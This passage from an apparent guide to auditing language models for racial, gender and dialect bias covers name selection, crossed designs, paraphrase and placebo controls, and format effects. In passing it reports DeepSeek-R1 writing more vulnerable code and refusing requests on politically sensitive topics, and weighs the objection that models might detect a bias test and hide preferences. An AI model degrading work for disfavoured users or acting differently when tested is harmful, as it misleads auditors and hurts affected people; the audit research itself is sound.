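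Picking from a list involves a trade-off between how clearly a name indicates a group and how many people in the group have it. Wei, Carvalho and Stamper (2024), in *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game*, point out that a rule such as "at least 90% of people with this name belong to the group" can favour unusual names. They ranked surnames by the probability that a member of the group has the name, which by Bayes' theorem is

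P(name | group) = P(group | name) × P(name) / P(group)

This ranking favours common names, including some that do not clearly signal a group. It places Smith third among surnames for Black Americans, but according to the 2010 census, about 565,000 people named Smith were Black and about 1.7 million were white. From these figures, a model could reasonably infer that a Smith is white. An auditor can avoid both extremes by setting a minimum for each probability.

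An auditor needs several names per group, because the right unit of analysis is often the name rather than the individual response. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses five names for each combination of race and gender, and repeats the analysis with each name left out in turn to check whether the result depends on any one of them. Where possible, it gives the men and women of a racial group the same surnames, so that only the first name signals gender. Five names are enough to detect one that gives unusual results, but too few to represent a population.

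Names in different groups should be similar in class, typical birth decade and frequency. They should also have similar numbers of tokens in every model under test. An and Rudinger note that "Nancy" is one token for BERT and two for GPT-2, so a list balanced for one model may be unbalanced for another. Exact matching won't always be possible. Class and race are linked, and a list of only high-status Black-associated names would represent few Black applicants. The auditor can instead include names of both high and low status and report the gap for each.

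Finally, the auditor should check that the model associates the signal with the intended group. Wei and colleagues asked each model whether statements such as "Mr. Johnson is African American" were true, and kept the title and surname combinations that it most clearly assigned to the intended group. One model, Phi-2, identified "Mr. Bean" as white but not "Ms. Bean". Versions of the models trained further to follow instructions refused to answer, although names still affected their decisions in the experiment itself.

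Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess whether the user behind each prompt was Black or white, with "unknown" as a third option. When a prompt stated that the user was Black, Llama and GPT-5.2 guessed correctly more than 99% of the time. With Black-associated first names, Llama guessed correctly for 5% to 11% of prompts and GPT-5.2 for 9% to 36%, depending on the list of names. With dialect, the rates were 15% for Llama and 10% for GPT-5.2, and with dialogue histories they were below 2%. In the résumé audit by Gaebler and colleagues, models usually identified the intended group more than 90% of the time. Those applications contained full names and other cues, such as pronouns, so the low rates for first names don't show that names in general are a weak signal.

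Weak recognition can hide a serious bias. Suppose a model scores people it takes to be Black 10 points lower than people it takes to be white, and that a name affects the score only through this guess. If the model guesses "Black" for a share q₁ of prompts with Black-associated names and a share q₂ of prompts with white-associated names, the audit will find a gap of

(q₁ − q₂) × 10 points

With Llama and the names from Elder and Hayes, the shares were about 5% and 2%, which would reduce the gap from 10 points to 0.3. An auditor who saw a 0.3-point gap might reasonably call the model fair, and a company might then use it on applications that make race much more obvious.

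A model can also react to a signal without connecting it to a group. OLMo never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers differed more between dialect and standard English prompts than those of either other model, with outcome ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 across the tasks. Checking a model's guesses therefore helps to interpret a gap but can't prove that none exists. A model's stated guess may also differ from whatever influences its advice.

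### Do explicit labels hide bias?

Developers train chatbots not to make racist statements, so a model might show less bias when a prompt mentions race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, made the most influential case for this view. They adapted the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They gave models tweets in African American English (AAE) and standard English and asked about the person who wrote each one. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

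When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4's strongest associations included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". For writers of AAE, they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". In a hypothetical trial where a tweet was the only evidence, eight models chose conviction 68.7% of the time for AAE and 62.1% for standard English. In a second trial, twelve models, told that the person had committed first-degree murder, chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for standard English. The researchers also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback. GPT-3.5 described African Americans more favourably than GPT-3 did, but its associations with AAE were about as negative.

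The experiment shows that a model can pass a bias test that uses explicit labels but fail one that uses dialect. However, courts do not decide cases from a single tweet, and all of the models tested date from 2023 or earlier. The researchers also tested whether a general bias against dialects or non-standard text could explain the stereotypes, and concluded that it could not do so adequately.

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found the reverse, that labelling a writer as a dialect speaker usually produced more bias than showing the dialect. They described two writers to ten models, either by showing the same passage in standard German and in a dialect such as Bavarian, or by stating which variety each person wrote in. The models then made choices about the writers, such as which should apply for work as a psychiatrist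 and which as a farmworker. Both methods produced strong stereotypes. For these decisions, the two methods differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and the label produced more bias in 88% of those 52. In a simpler task, where the models matched adjectives to writers, the figure was 70% of 44.

The contrast also appears within English. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same matched pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues and had three newer models rate them for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the AAE versions less favourably, and even less favourably when the prompt named the dialect.

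These findings may differ because the studies used different kinds of label. Hofmann and colleagues' explicit prompts named a racial group, whereas the other two teams named a dialect. Bui and colleagues note that safety work has concentrated on problems such as racism and sexism and largely overlooked dialect, so a model may have learned to be careful about the words "African American" but not about "Bavarian". This explanation is plausible, but none of the three studies tests it.

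Even for race, explicit labels don't reliably hide differences. In the advice tasks of Weeber and colleagues and of Tonneau and colleagues, stating a user's race had more effect than giving a name. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that stating a Black identity made refusals more common and writing requests in dialect made them rarer. A larger effect is not always unfavourable to the group, since a model may overcompensate when a prompt mentions race. The evidence supports testing both explicit and implicit signals, but it doesn't support a general rule that implicit signals reveal a model's true attitude.

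The results of dialect tests also depend on how realistic the dialect is. Tonneau and colleagues had a language model translate their requests, and a native speaker then checked all 546 translated parts and corrected two. Many other researchers insert dialect features by rule. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that such text lowered models' performance on reasoning problems considerably less than versions written by people did, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026). Artificial dialect may therefore understate the difficulties that real speakers face. It can also exaggerate how often dialect features occur. De Timmerman and colleagues looked for five well-known grammatical features in 100 five-turn excerpts from interviews with speakers of African American English, and found none of them in 37 excerpts.

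Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several signals that occur in real use, and reporting the gap for each signal along with the range across signals. For a résumé-screening tool, these would include names, colleges and memberships. For a medical chatbot, which may never learn its users' names, the way people write and what they have said before would matter more.

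## Choosing the cells and the control conditions

Once the auditor has chosen her signals, she must choose which combinations of name, résumé, wording and list position to run. Anything that differs on average between the group A prompts and the group B prompts can produce a gap, so both groups should get the same résumés, wordings and positions equally often. She also needs some conditions in which nobody's group changes, because a model that reacts to every small edit will react to a new name too.

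### Giving both groups the same materials

The safest design is full crossing, which combines every signal with every base case. Vohra and Ravikiran used three fields (hiring, lending and medical triage) and put each of 40 names on each of 12 applications per field, which gave 480 prompts per field. The names covered eight combinations of race and sex, so each combination appeared on every application five times. An unusually strong application then raises the average for every group equally, so it can't create a gap between groups.

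Full crossing quickly multiplies the number of prompts. With three wordings and four list positions, those 480 combinations become 5,760 prompts, each of which needs several draws. Auditors often run a subset instead, but a carelessly chosen subset can tie groups to particular base cases. Suppose an auditor has six résumés and a list of ten names that alternates between group A and group B. She works through both lists in order, returning to the top of each when it runs out. Because six and ten are both even, résumés 1, 3 and 5 get only group A names, and résumés 2, 4 and 6 get only group B names. If the odd-numbered résumés are better, she will mistake the difference in résumé quality for a bias toward group A.

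Vohra and Ravikiran made this kind of mistake in a side experiment on the wording of the instructions, and reported it in detail. Their schedule assigned Black-associated names to applications that had averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original instructions, and white-associated names to applications that had averaged 3.39. With one of the new wordings, models appeared to rate Black applicants 0.32 points lower. When they compared both groups on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points. They then reassigned the names so that every application had the same number from each group, and again found almost no difference.

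An auditor can catch this error before sending any prompts by counting how often each group appears on each résumé. She should count again after collecting the responses, because refusals and unreadable answers can unbalance the design.

When a model compares several candidates in one prompt, the auditor also has to control for list position. If the candidates differ in quality too, the auditor has to balance group, quality and position together. A Graeco-Latin square does this in four prompts. In the example below, the number is the quality of the application, from 1 (strongest) to 4 (weakest).

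| Prompt | Listed first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| 2 | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| 4 | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

In a Latin square, each group appears once in each position and once at each level of quality. If models favor the first candidate, every group gets that advantage once. Vohra and Ravikiran used Latin squares for their side-by-side rankings.

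In a single square, the strongest application comes first only in prompt 1, where it has a white-associated name. If models favour the first candidate only when the application is strong, only white applicants will benefit. The auditor can fix this by adding three more squares in which the groups trade places, so that each group has the strongest application in first position once.

### Who gets the blame in a quarrel?

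When a prompt involves two people, the choice of cells determines which questions the auditor can answer. Suppose a man reads his girlfriend's messages and asks a chatbot whether he was wrong. An auditor swaps the genders, so that a woman has read her boyfriend's messages, and finds that the model blames the man more than the woman. This result doesn't show whether the model is harsher on men who misbehave or more protective of women who are wronged.

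Let b be the rate of blame when a woman wrongs a man. Let h be the extra blame when the wrongdoer is a man, and p the extra blame when the person wronged is a woman. If these effects simply add up, the four possible cells are:

| | Woman wronged | Man wronged |
|---|---|---|
| Man at fault | b + h + p | b + h |
| Woman at fault | b + p | b |

Swapping both genders at once compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, and the difference is h + p. A gap of 20 points could be all harshness to men, all protection of women or any mixture, and more draws will not separate the two effects. With all four cells, the auditor can estimate h from the difference between the rows and p from the difference between the columns.

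Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, used only two of these cells for couples. Their benchmark, GAMA-Bench, contains 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator has clearly behaved badly. They wrote each scenario without genders, then made one version that begins "I am a man" and one that begins "I am a woman". In the relationship scenarios, the man has a girlfriend and the woman has a boyfriend. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used Gemini 3 Pro to judge how far each reply, including its own, blamed the narrator. On average, the models assigned full blame to men about 23 percentage points more often than to women. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 90% for men and 68% for women.

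Popular AI (2026), in *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?*, points out that this design changes two identities together and so cannot separate their effects. GAMA-Bench offers a partial answer in its other scenarios, such as disputes at work, where only the narrator has a stated gender. The gap in full blame there was about 6 points, which is evidence that the models were harsher on men even when the other person was not identified as a woman. Subtracting these 6 points from the 23 does not show how much of the gap comes from protection of women, because the scenarios differ and models might also be harsher on men in relationships than at work.

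Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) ran all four cells in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*. They took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and had GPT-4o rewrite each post for every combination of genders. The table shows how often each model found the writer at fault.

| Model | Man writes about a woman | Man about a man | Woman about a woman | Woman about a man |
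|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 23% | 14% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen-32B | 30% | 20% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama-70B | 11% | 7% | 10% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 6% | 3% | 5% | 2% |

An auditor of GPT-5 mini who had only the first and last columns would have found that it blames men 10 points more often, and might have called it harsh on men. The other two columns show that the writer's gender accounts for only 1 or 2 of those points and the other person's gender for 8 or 9. The other person's gender also mattered more than the writer's in the remaining three models.

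Sharma and colleagues express the same result in odds, which makes it look much larger. Their regression, which estimates the change for a single post, found that making the other person a woman multiplied the odds of blame by 9.2 for GPT-5 mini. Across all posts by men, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.8.

Using four cells adds a complication because two of them turn a romantic couple into a same-sex couple. If models judged same-sex couples differently, the sum of the two middle columns would be higher or lower than the sum of the two outer ones. For GPT-5 mini, the middle columns add up to 35 and the outer ones to 36, and the regressions found no significant difference of this kind in any model. The researchers also repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts not about romantic partners. The other person's gender still had a clear effect in all four models, though smaller in most, and the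 writer's gender had a clear effect in three.

These results make it plausible that much of the 23-point gap in GAMA-Bench comes from protection of women. They do not prove it, because the materials differ so much. The models cleared the Reddit writers in 75% to 96% of cases, whereas every narrator in GAMA-Bench has done something wrong. The Reddit edits also sometimes changed more than one person's gender. When GPT-4o changed a male writer to a woman, for example, it also changed his wife to a husband and made any pregnancy the writer's.

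Both studies compare men with women, so neither can show whether models are lenient with women or severe with men. Distinguishing the two requires a version in which the genders are unknown.

### What each control rules out

Leaving out the signal is one of six common controls.

| Control | What the auditor does | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | Removes the name or other signal | Whether one group gains or the other loses |
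| Identical re-run | Sends the same prompt again | How much answers vary by chance |
| Matched paraphrase | Rewords as much text as the signal changes | How much answers vary after any edit of that size |
| Irrelevant attribute | Changes a detail such as a hobby | Whether the model reacts to personal details in general |
| Same-group placebo | Swaps one group A name for another | How much answers vary between names when the group stays the same |
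| Planted disparity | Builds in a gap of known size | Whether the audit would find a real gap |

In the earlier example, the model advanced 52% of résumés with group A names and 48% of those with group B names. If it advances 52% of the same résumés without a name, group B names lower applicants' chances of an interview, whereas a rate of 48% would mean that group A names raise them. But a résumé with no name is unusual, and Tonneau and colleagues found that Black-associated and white-associated names changed answers in nearly the same way compared with no name. An auditor who compared only Black-associated names with no name could therefore mistake the effect of having a name for racial bias.

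Two of the controls require no extra sampling if the design already has several names per group and several draws per prompt. The repeated draws serve as identical re-runs. For the placebo, the auditor can split the five group A names into a set of two and a set of three, which she can do in ten ways, and calculate the gap between the two sets each time. If these splits often produce gaps of 4 points, a 4-point gap between groups A and B is weak evidence of a group difference. This comparison is slightly too strict because averages over fewer names vary more, so by chance alone the splits will typically produce gaps about 1.4 times as large as those between two full sets of five.

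*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how same-group swaps can change the interpretation of a result. The study tested retrieval models, which convert résumés and job advertisements into lists of numbers so that software can rank the résumés by similarity to the advertisement. The researchers took the five top-ranked résumés for each job and changed the names to signal a different race or gender. On average across four models, a résumé dropped out of the top five 46% of the time. Swapping in names from the same group, matched for how common they are, had a very similar effect, so the 46% figure is not by itself evidence of discrimination. Even replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of the top five for one model, Mistral's mistral-embed.

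These figures are high partly because a résumé in the top five can only keep its place or lose it, so any disturbance looks like harm. Comparing the two directions of change is more informative. With mistral-embed, changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63% of the résumés from the top five, while the reverse change removed 28%. If the model were merely oversensitive to name changes, the two percentages would be about equal, so it seems to have favoured men.

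Seshadri and colleagues had six models summarise résumés. Changing the name to suggest a different race altered measures of the summaries, such as positivity and reading ease, in five of the six models, while changing it to suggest a different gender made almost no difference. The gender change also replaces the first name, so it acts as a control. A general sensitivity to names is therefore unlikely to explain differences that appear only for race.

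Varying an irrelevant attribute also helps to show whether a result is specific to the attribute being audited. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under names suggesting four different races and allowed ties, the models tied them every time. The models also tied every set of four applicants of the same race and sex who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Tied rankings therefore weren't a special response to race, which is evidence against the objection that the models spotted a test for racism and hid their preferences.

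### Would the audit find a real gap?

An audit may find no disparity because it isn't sensitive enough to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran tested the sensitivity of their audit by planting disparities of four sizes in the triage rankings and running the usual analysis.

| Planted | Recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
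| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the intervals for the two smallest include zero. The analysis could easily have missed real disparities that small, and the earlier findings the researchers set out to test were about that size. They acknowledge this and rely more on other evidence for their null results.

Adding a disparity to the answers tests only the calculation, not whether the model detected the signal. To test detection, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in patient descriptions and asked two models, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one. Making the patient a year older, which should not affect this answer, had little or no effect. A hiring auditor could test the whole process by instructing the model to favour group A and checking whether she finds the resulting gap.

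### Swapping gender compared with rewording a sentence

Yang and colleagues made the most thorough case for the paraphrase control. They tested two versions of DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions, after removing those where gender was medically relevant. The smaller model changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions when they swapped the patient's gender and to 14.1% when they instead had GPT-5.2 reword one sentence, a difference that chance could easily produce. Without the second figure, the first would look like strong evidence of gender bias. For the larger model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference, so rewording did not account for the whole effect of the gender swap.

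The control rewording has to change about as much of the text as the targeted edit it is compared with. In a test with 100 patient descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B's advice on whether the patient could manage at home changed in 6% of cases when the researchers reworded 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when they reworded 60%. They therefore measured what share of the tokens each targeted edit changed and told GPT-5.2 to change the same share.

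They then reanalysed MedPerturb, a dataset from which Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) had concluded that gender and writing style influence medical advice from language models. It contains 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions about whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needs tests or a referral. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added colourful language. With two models and five statistical measures, this made 120 tests. After they corrected for the number of tests, only five showed a larger effect than the matched paraphrase. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

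The count of 5 in 120 is less decisive than it sounds, because the tests overlap heavily (all five measures describe the same models' reactions to the same descriptions) and 100 descriptions are too few to detect a small effect. Still, the reanalysis shows how much the choice of control matters. Yang and colleagues also compared each edit with identical re-runs, for every combination of edit, question and model. The edit changed the answers more than chance did in 14 of the 24 combinations, but 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect relative to the paraphrase. Some of this drop may be due to the two tests using different statistics.

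Q-Pain, a set of 50 descriptions of patients in pain, gave a similar result. Its creators reported in 2021 that GPT-2 Large was more likely to deny pain treatment to some groups, especially Asian men. They compared eight combinations of race and gender in pairs, and 7 of the 28 comparisons were significant. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment and found 5 significant comparisons. In 4 of those, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect on the probability of denying treatment.

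This does not by itself refute the original finding, because two effects can both be significant while one is far larger. The right approach is to test the difference between them. Yang and colleagues ran such a test for Black and Asian patients compared with white patients, using GPT-2 Large and two newer models. None of the three models showed a significant racial disadvantage relative to the paraphrase.

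The method does find bias when the evidence is strong. In another experiment, two Qwen3 models classified the subjects of 4,472 short biographies as professors or nurses. Yang and colleagues measured the log-odds of each answer, which is ln(p / (1 − p)) for an answer with probability p. Rewriting a biography to be about a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. The shift was highly significant compared with the paraphrase. However, the models gave nearly certain answers for most biographies, so the shift rarely changed the final answer. For the larger model, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

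### Is a paraphrase a fair control?

The biographies show that comparing flip rates can hide a serious bias, because a flip rate does not record the direction of the flips. Suppose changing the names on 100 résumés from group B to group A flips 14 decisions, all from no to yes, and a paraphrase also flips 14, seven in each direction. The flip rates are identical, so an auditor who compared only those would miss that changing the names raised the selection rate by 14 percentage points while the paraphrase left it unchanged.

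In another reanalysis, Yang and colleagues used DiscrimEval, a set of decision scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues (2023). On Llama 3.1 70B, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average across 70 scenarios. Yet none of the 14 demographic contrasts they tested, including this one, changed the answers significantly more than a matched paraphrase did. The tests measured how much the answers changed, regardless of direction. They are good evidence that Llama is sensitive to rewording in these scenarios, but they don't show whether it consistently favours Black people. To find out, an auditor would subtract the average signed shift after a paraphrase from the average signed shift after the change of race.

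A paraphrase can also change the meaning. One MedPerturb patient describes "a somewhat intense ache" after sneezing, which the paraphrase changed to "a fairly intense ache". A doctor might take the second as slightly worse. Yang and colleagues accept that such changes inflate the baseline and make a real gender effect harder to detect. They therefore read a null result as a failure to distinguish the effect of gender from that of paraphrasing, which does not show that gender has no effect.

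Matching edits by the number of tokens changed only roughly matches their importance, because one changed word in the description of a symptom can matter more than ten in a greeting. Large edits are also hard to match by token count. Of the 196 paraphrases that had to change more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 came within half a percentage point of the target, compared with 153 of the 157 that had to change 5% or less.

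For names, a same-group swap is usually the better control because it changes only the name. A paraphrase is more useful for signals that have no same-group alternative, such as pronouns. Instability is still harmful when a control produces it too. If a patient gets different advice after a change of gender, the advice is arbitrary even if rewording a sentence would also have changed it. Seshadri and colleagues make the same point about applicants who drop out of a ranking. The cause still affects the remedy, because removing gender from the prompt will do little for a model that reacts to any change in the text.

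### Framing conditions need the same controls

Auditors also test how the framing of a request affects the answer when no individual's group is at issue. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike tested whether the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

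The researchers started with plain coding tasks. As Lawfare explains, they then added a context, such as "for a financial institution", a political trigger, such as "run by Uyghurs", or both. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that they used 50 tasks and 121 configurations of these additions and ran each prompt five times, for 30,250 tests. They scored the code from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

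The Hacker News (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without any trigger words. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, it did so in 27.2% of cases, a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 43%.

The comparison has the same flaw as the two-cell test of blame. The 19% baseline comes from prompts without trigger words, while the other prompt adds both an industrial control system and Tibet. Models might write less secure code for industrial equipment wherever it is. To isolate the effect of Tibet, an auditor needs the same industrial prompt with no location, and preferably a third version set somewhere politically neutral, such as Norway. The third version is a placebo that would show whether naming a place has an effect, regardless of which place it is.

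The total of 30,250 tests also makes the figures look more precise than they are. Each configuration has only 250 answers, from fifty tasks run five times. If both percentages come from 250 independent answers, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points, and the gap is about 2.2 standard errors. That is moderate evidence if the comparison was chosen in advance, but much weaker evidence if it was picked from more than a hundred configurations. Comparing the answers task by task would give a more precise estimate. A consistent rise across many political triggers, with none for neutral places, would be more convincing than any single figure.

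Refusals also complicate the comparison. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*. The code it did write may come from easier or harder tasks than the baseline code, so running every task in every condition no longer ensures a balanced comparison. An auditor can restore the balance by comparing only the tasks that the model completed in both conditions, and report the refusals separately.

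A later test used better-matched conditions. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one, with vulnerabilities 19% more likely when the client was a US defence contractor. Both prompts name a client, so naming one can't explain the difference. Comparing two American organisations would show how much the code varies when the client changes but the country doesn't.

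## How the task format and setting change the result

Published audits disagree about whether language models favour minorities and women or discriminate against them, even when they test the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) compares eight earlier audits. The table below counts their findings by the task and the number of people in each prompt.

| Task | People per prompt | Favoured minorities or women | Disfavoured them | Mixed |
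|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | One | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Yes-or-no decision | One | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rating | Several | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rating and decision | One and several | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nghiem and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B in two ways. When the models chose from a set of job candidates, they preferred women. When they set a salary for one candidate at a time, they offered women less than equally qualified men. The task and the number of candidates changed together, so the audit can't show which change caused the reversal.

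Format can't explain all the disagreement. Six of the eight audits showed the model one person at a time, yet two of those found bias in favour of minorities or women and four found bias against them. The audits also differed in their models, signals and base cases, and Gao and colleagues saw the gap change direction between older and newer models. An auditor has to keep everything else the same to isolate the effect of format.

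### One set of requests, three tasks

Lukk used requests for financial help modelled on real crowdfunding campaigns. He wrote 15 scenarios about medical bills, rent and education, each with five accounts of how the person came to need money. He combined these 75 appeals with four racial groups and two genders to make 600 requests. Only the names signalled race and gender, and Lukk chose names that people associate with similar levels of competence and hard work.

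Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked small sets of requests by priority, and divided $10,000 among the same sets. Transparent sets repeated one appeal word for word under names from different groups. Disguised sets paired each name with a different appeal, which made the comparison less obvious. Lukk rotated the names so that each race appeared with each appeal and in each position equally often.

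| Compared with white claimants | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 points higher | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 points higher | 0.044 places lower (interval includes zero) |
| Asian | 0.05 points higher | 0.067 places lower |

Lukk concludes that the audit format changes the direction of bias. The evidence for a reversal comes mainly from Asian claimants, since Black claimants lost their advantage in the rankings but did not fall behind. The effects are also small, since a gap of 0.067 places amounts to one place in every 15 rankings.

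The contrast was greater in the money task. The typical model gave everyone the same amount every time in transparent sets that varied race, but only 2% of the time in disguised sets. The average racial gap was $36 in transparent sets and $121 in disguised ones, and the average gender gap was $25 and $102, respectively. Lukk infers that audits with nearly identical prompts understate the disparities that models produce in more natural settings.

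The size of that increase is uncertain because chance inflates absolute gaps. Equal splitting removes chance differences from the transparent sets, but the disguised sets still contain them. If a model had no racial preference but its payments varied with a standard deviation of $1,000 for reasons unrelated to race, chance alone would produce an average gap of about $100 with 120 disguised sets per model, as in this study. The rankings are a useful check because their gaps have a direction. When Vohra and Ravikiran recalculated them from Lukk's data, Asian claimants were 0.050 places behind white claimants in transparent sets and 0.075 behind in disguised ones. The ranking gap therefore grew by half, while the dollar gap more than tripled.

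The reason for a person's need mattered much more than their name. In one rent appeal, the writer lost a job because of weak sales, quit hoping to find better work, or was fired for missing shifts because of drinking, depending on the version. Across all scenarios, people whose trouble had an outside cause received an average of $469 more than people who had made a poor choice, who received $691 more than those with a stigmatised cause such as alcoholism. Adding that the person had taken steps to recover increased the amount by another $795 on average, although one model, Grok 4.20, raised this average. These differences are roughly four to seven times the racial gap in disguised sets, and their direction was the same in all three tasks.

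The size of the gaps still depended on the instructions. In disguised sets, the median gap between outside causes and poor choices was $165 with a prompt only about "funding priority" and $381 with an instruction to consider who was most deserving.

### Does the reversal occur in other fields?

Vohra and Ravikiran tested Lukk's claim on their hiring, lending and triage applications, using his 40 names. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated single applications, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked applications in sets of four.

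The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering four demographic contrasts in each field and format. None remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In their main test, fixed in advance, they examined whether the gap between Black and white job applicants differed between ratings and rankings. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

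Black applicants may still have a small but real advantage in ratings. They scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, about half the advantage in Lukk's study, but only 0.003 points higher in triage. In hiring rankings, Black and white applicants ranked almost equally. After collecting more data, Vohra and Ravikiran used an equivalence test to rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places.

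This is good evidence against a general rule that models favour minorities in ratings and penalise them in rankings, but it does not refute Lukk's original finding. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and Lukk did not, so part of the reversal may come from forcing models to put equal candidates in order. The equivalence result also covers only hiring. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking gaps the design could reliably detect were about 0.13 and 0.23 places respectively, well above the 0.067 that Lukk reported.

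The main test and the equivalence test both compare Black and white applicants, but Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The clear penalty was for Asian claimants, and the hiring data are too imprecise to rule out a penalty of the same size for Asian applicants.

Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's own appeals on their five models. Black claimants again did better in ratings and Asian claimants did worse in rankings, but both confidence intervals included zero. Vohra and Ravikiran conjecture that something about the charity appeals causes the pattern.

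### What happens when a model can't call it a tie

Lukk's ranking task treated tied answers as invalid, but models still tied claimants in 6.8% of the transparent race sets, compared with 0.06% of the disguised ones. Including these ties hardly changes the gap for Asian claimants, but can't show how the other answers would have changed if the prompt had allowed ties.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested the effect of allowing ties. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and added a section of activities and interests that hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open models then compared the résumés in pairs. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine declared a tie at least 94% of the time. When it forbade them, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. In forced comparisons with Anglo applicants, the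 ratio between the groups' selection rates was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination, but the gap disappeared once the models could declare a tie.

Chen and Xiao call the ratio spurious and attribute it to the format. Under forced choice, models also tended to choose résumés with the extra section over those without it, most often when the section had no ethnic cues. This suggests that they favored more complete documents.

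A model that declares a tie may still have a preference that is too weak to outweigh the option of a tie. That preference matters when an employer has one interview slot and must pick someone. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports an example among models that return a probability for each possible answer. The models were asked which of two people did something when the text did not contain the answer. A commercial model called Jev correctly chose "unknown" 99.5% of the time, yet the probabilities it gave the remaining answers leaned towards the stereotype. An auditor should therefore allow ties if the company will allow them, forbid them if it won't, and run the other version as a check.

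List order needs the same care. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, being listed first improved rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so the position effect is at least comparable but not reliably larger. Some other models are far more sensitive to order. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that swapping two answer options changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model.

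Part of an apparent position effect may be a response to labels. In an experiment in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), a model did well when the best résumé came first, largely because it favoured the label "A", which the first résumé always had. An auditor who shuffles the résumés but always labels them A, B and C in order can't separate the two effects.

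Balancing the order of applicants stops position from creating a group gap in the audit, but a company using the model may not balance it. If the company lists applicants alphabetically, people named Adams will gain a small advantage over people named Washington, and surnames are not evenly distributed across racial groups.

### Salaries, job suggestions and written comments

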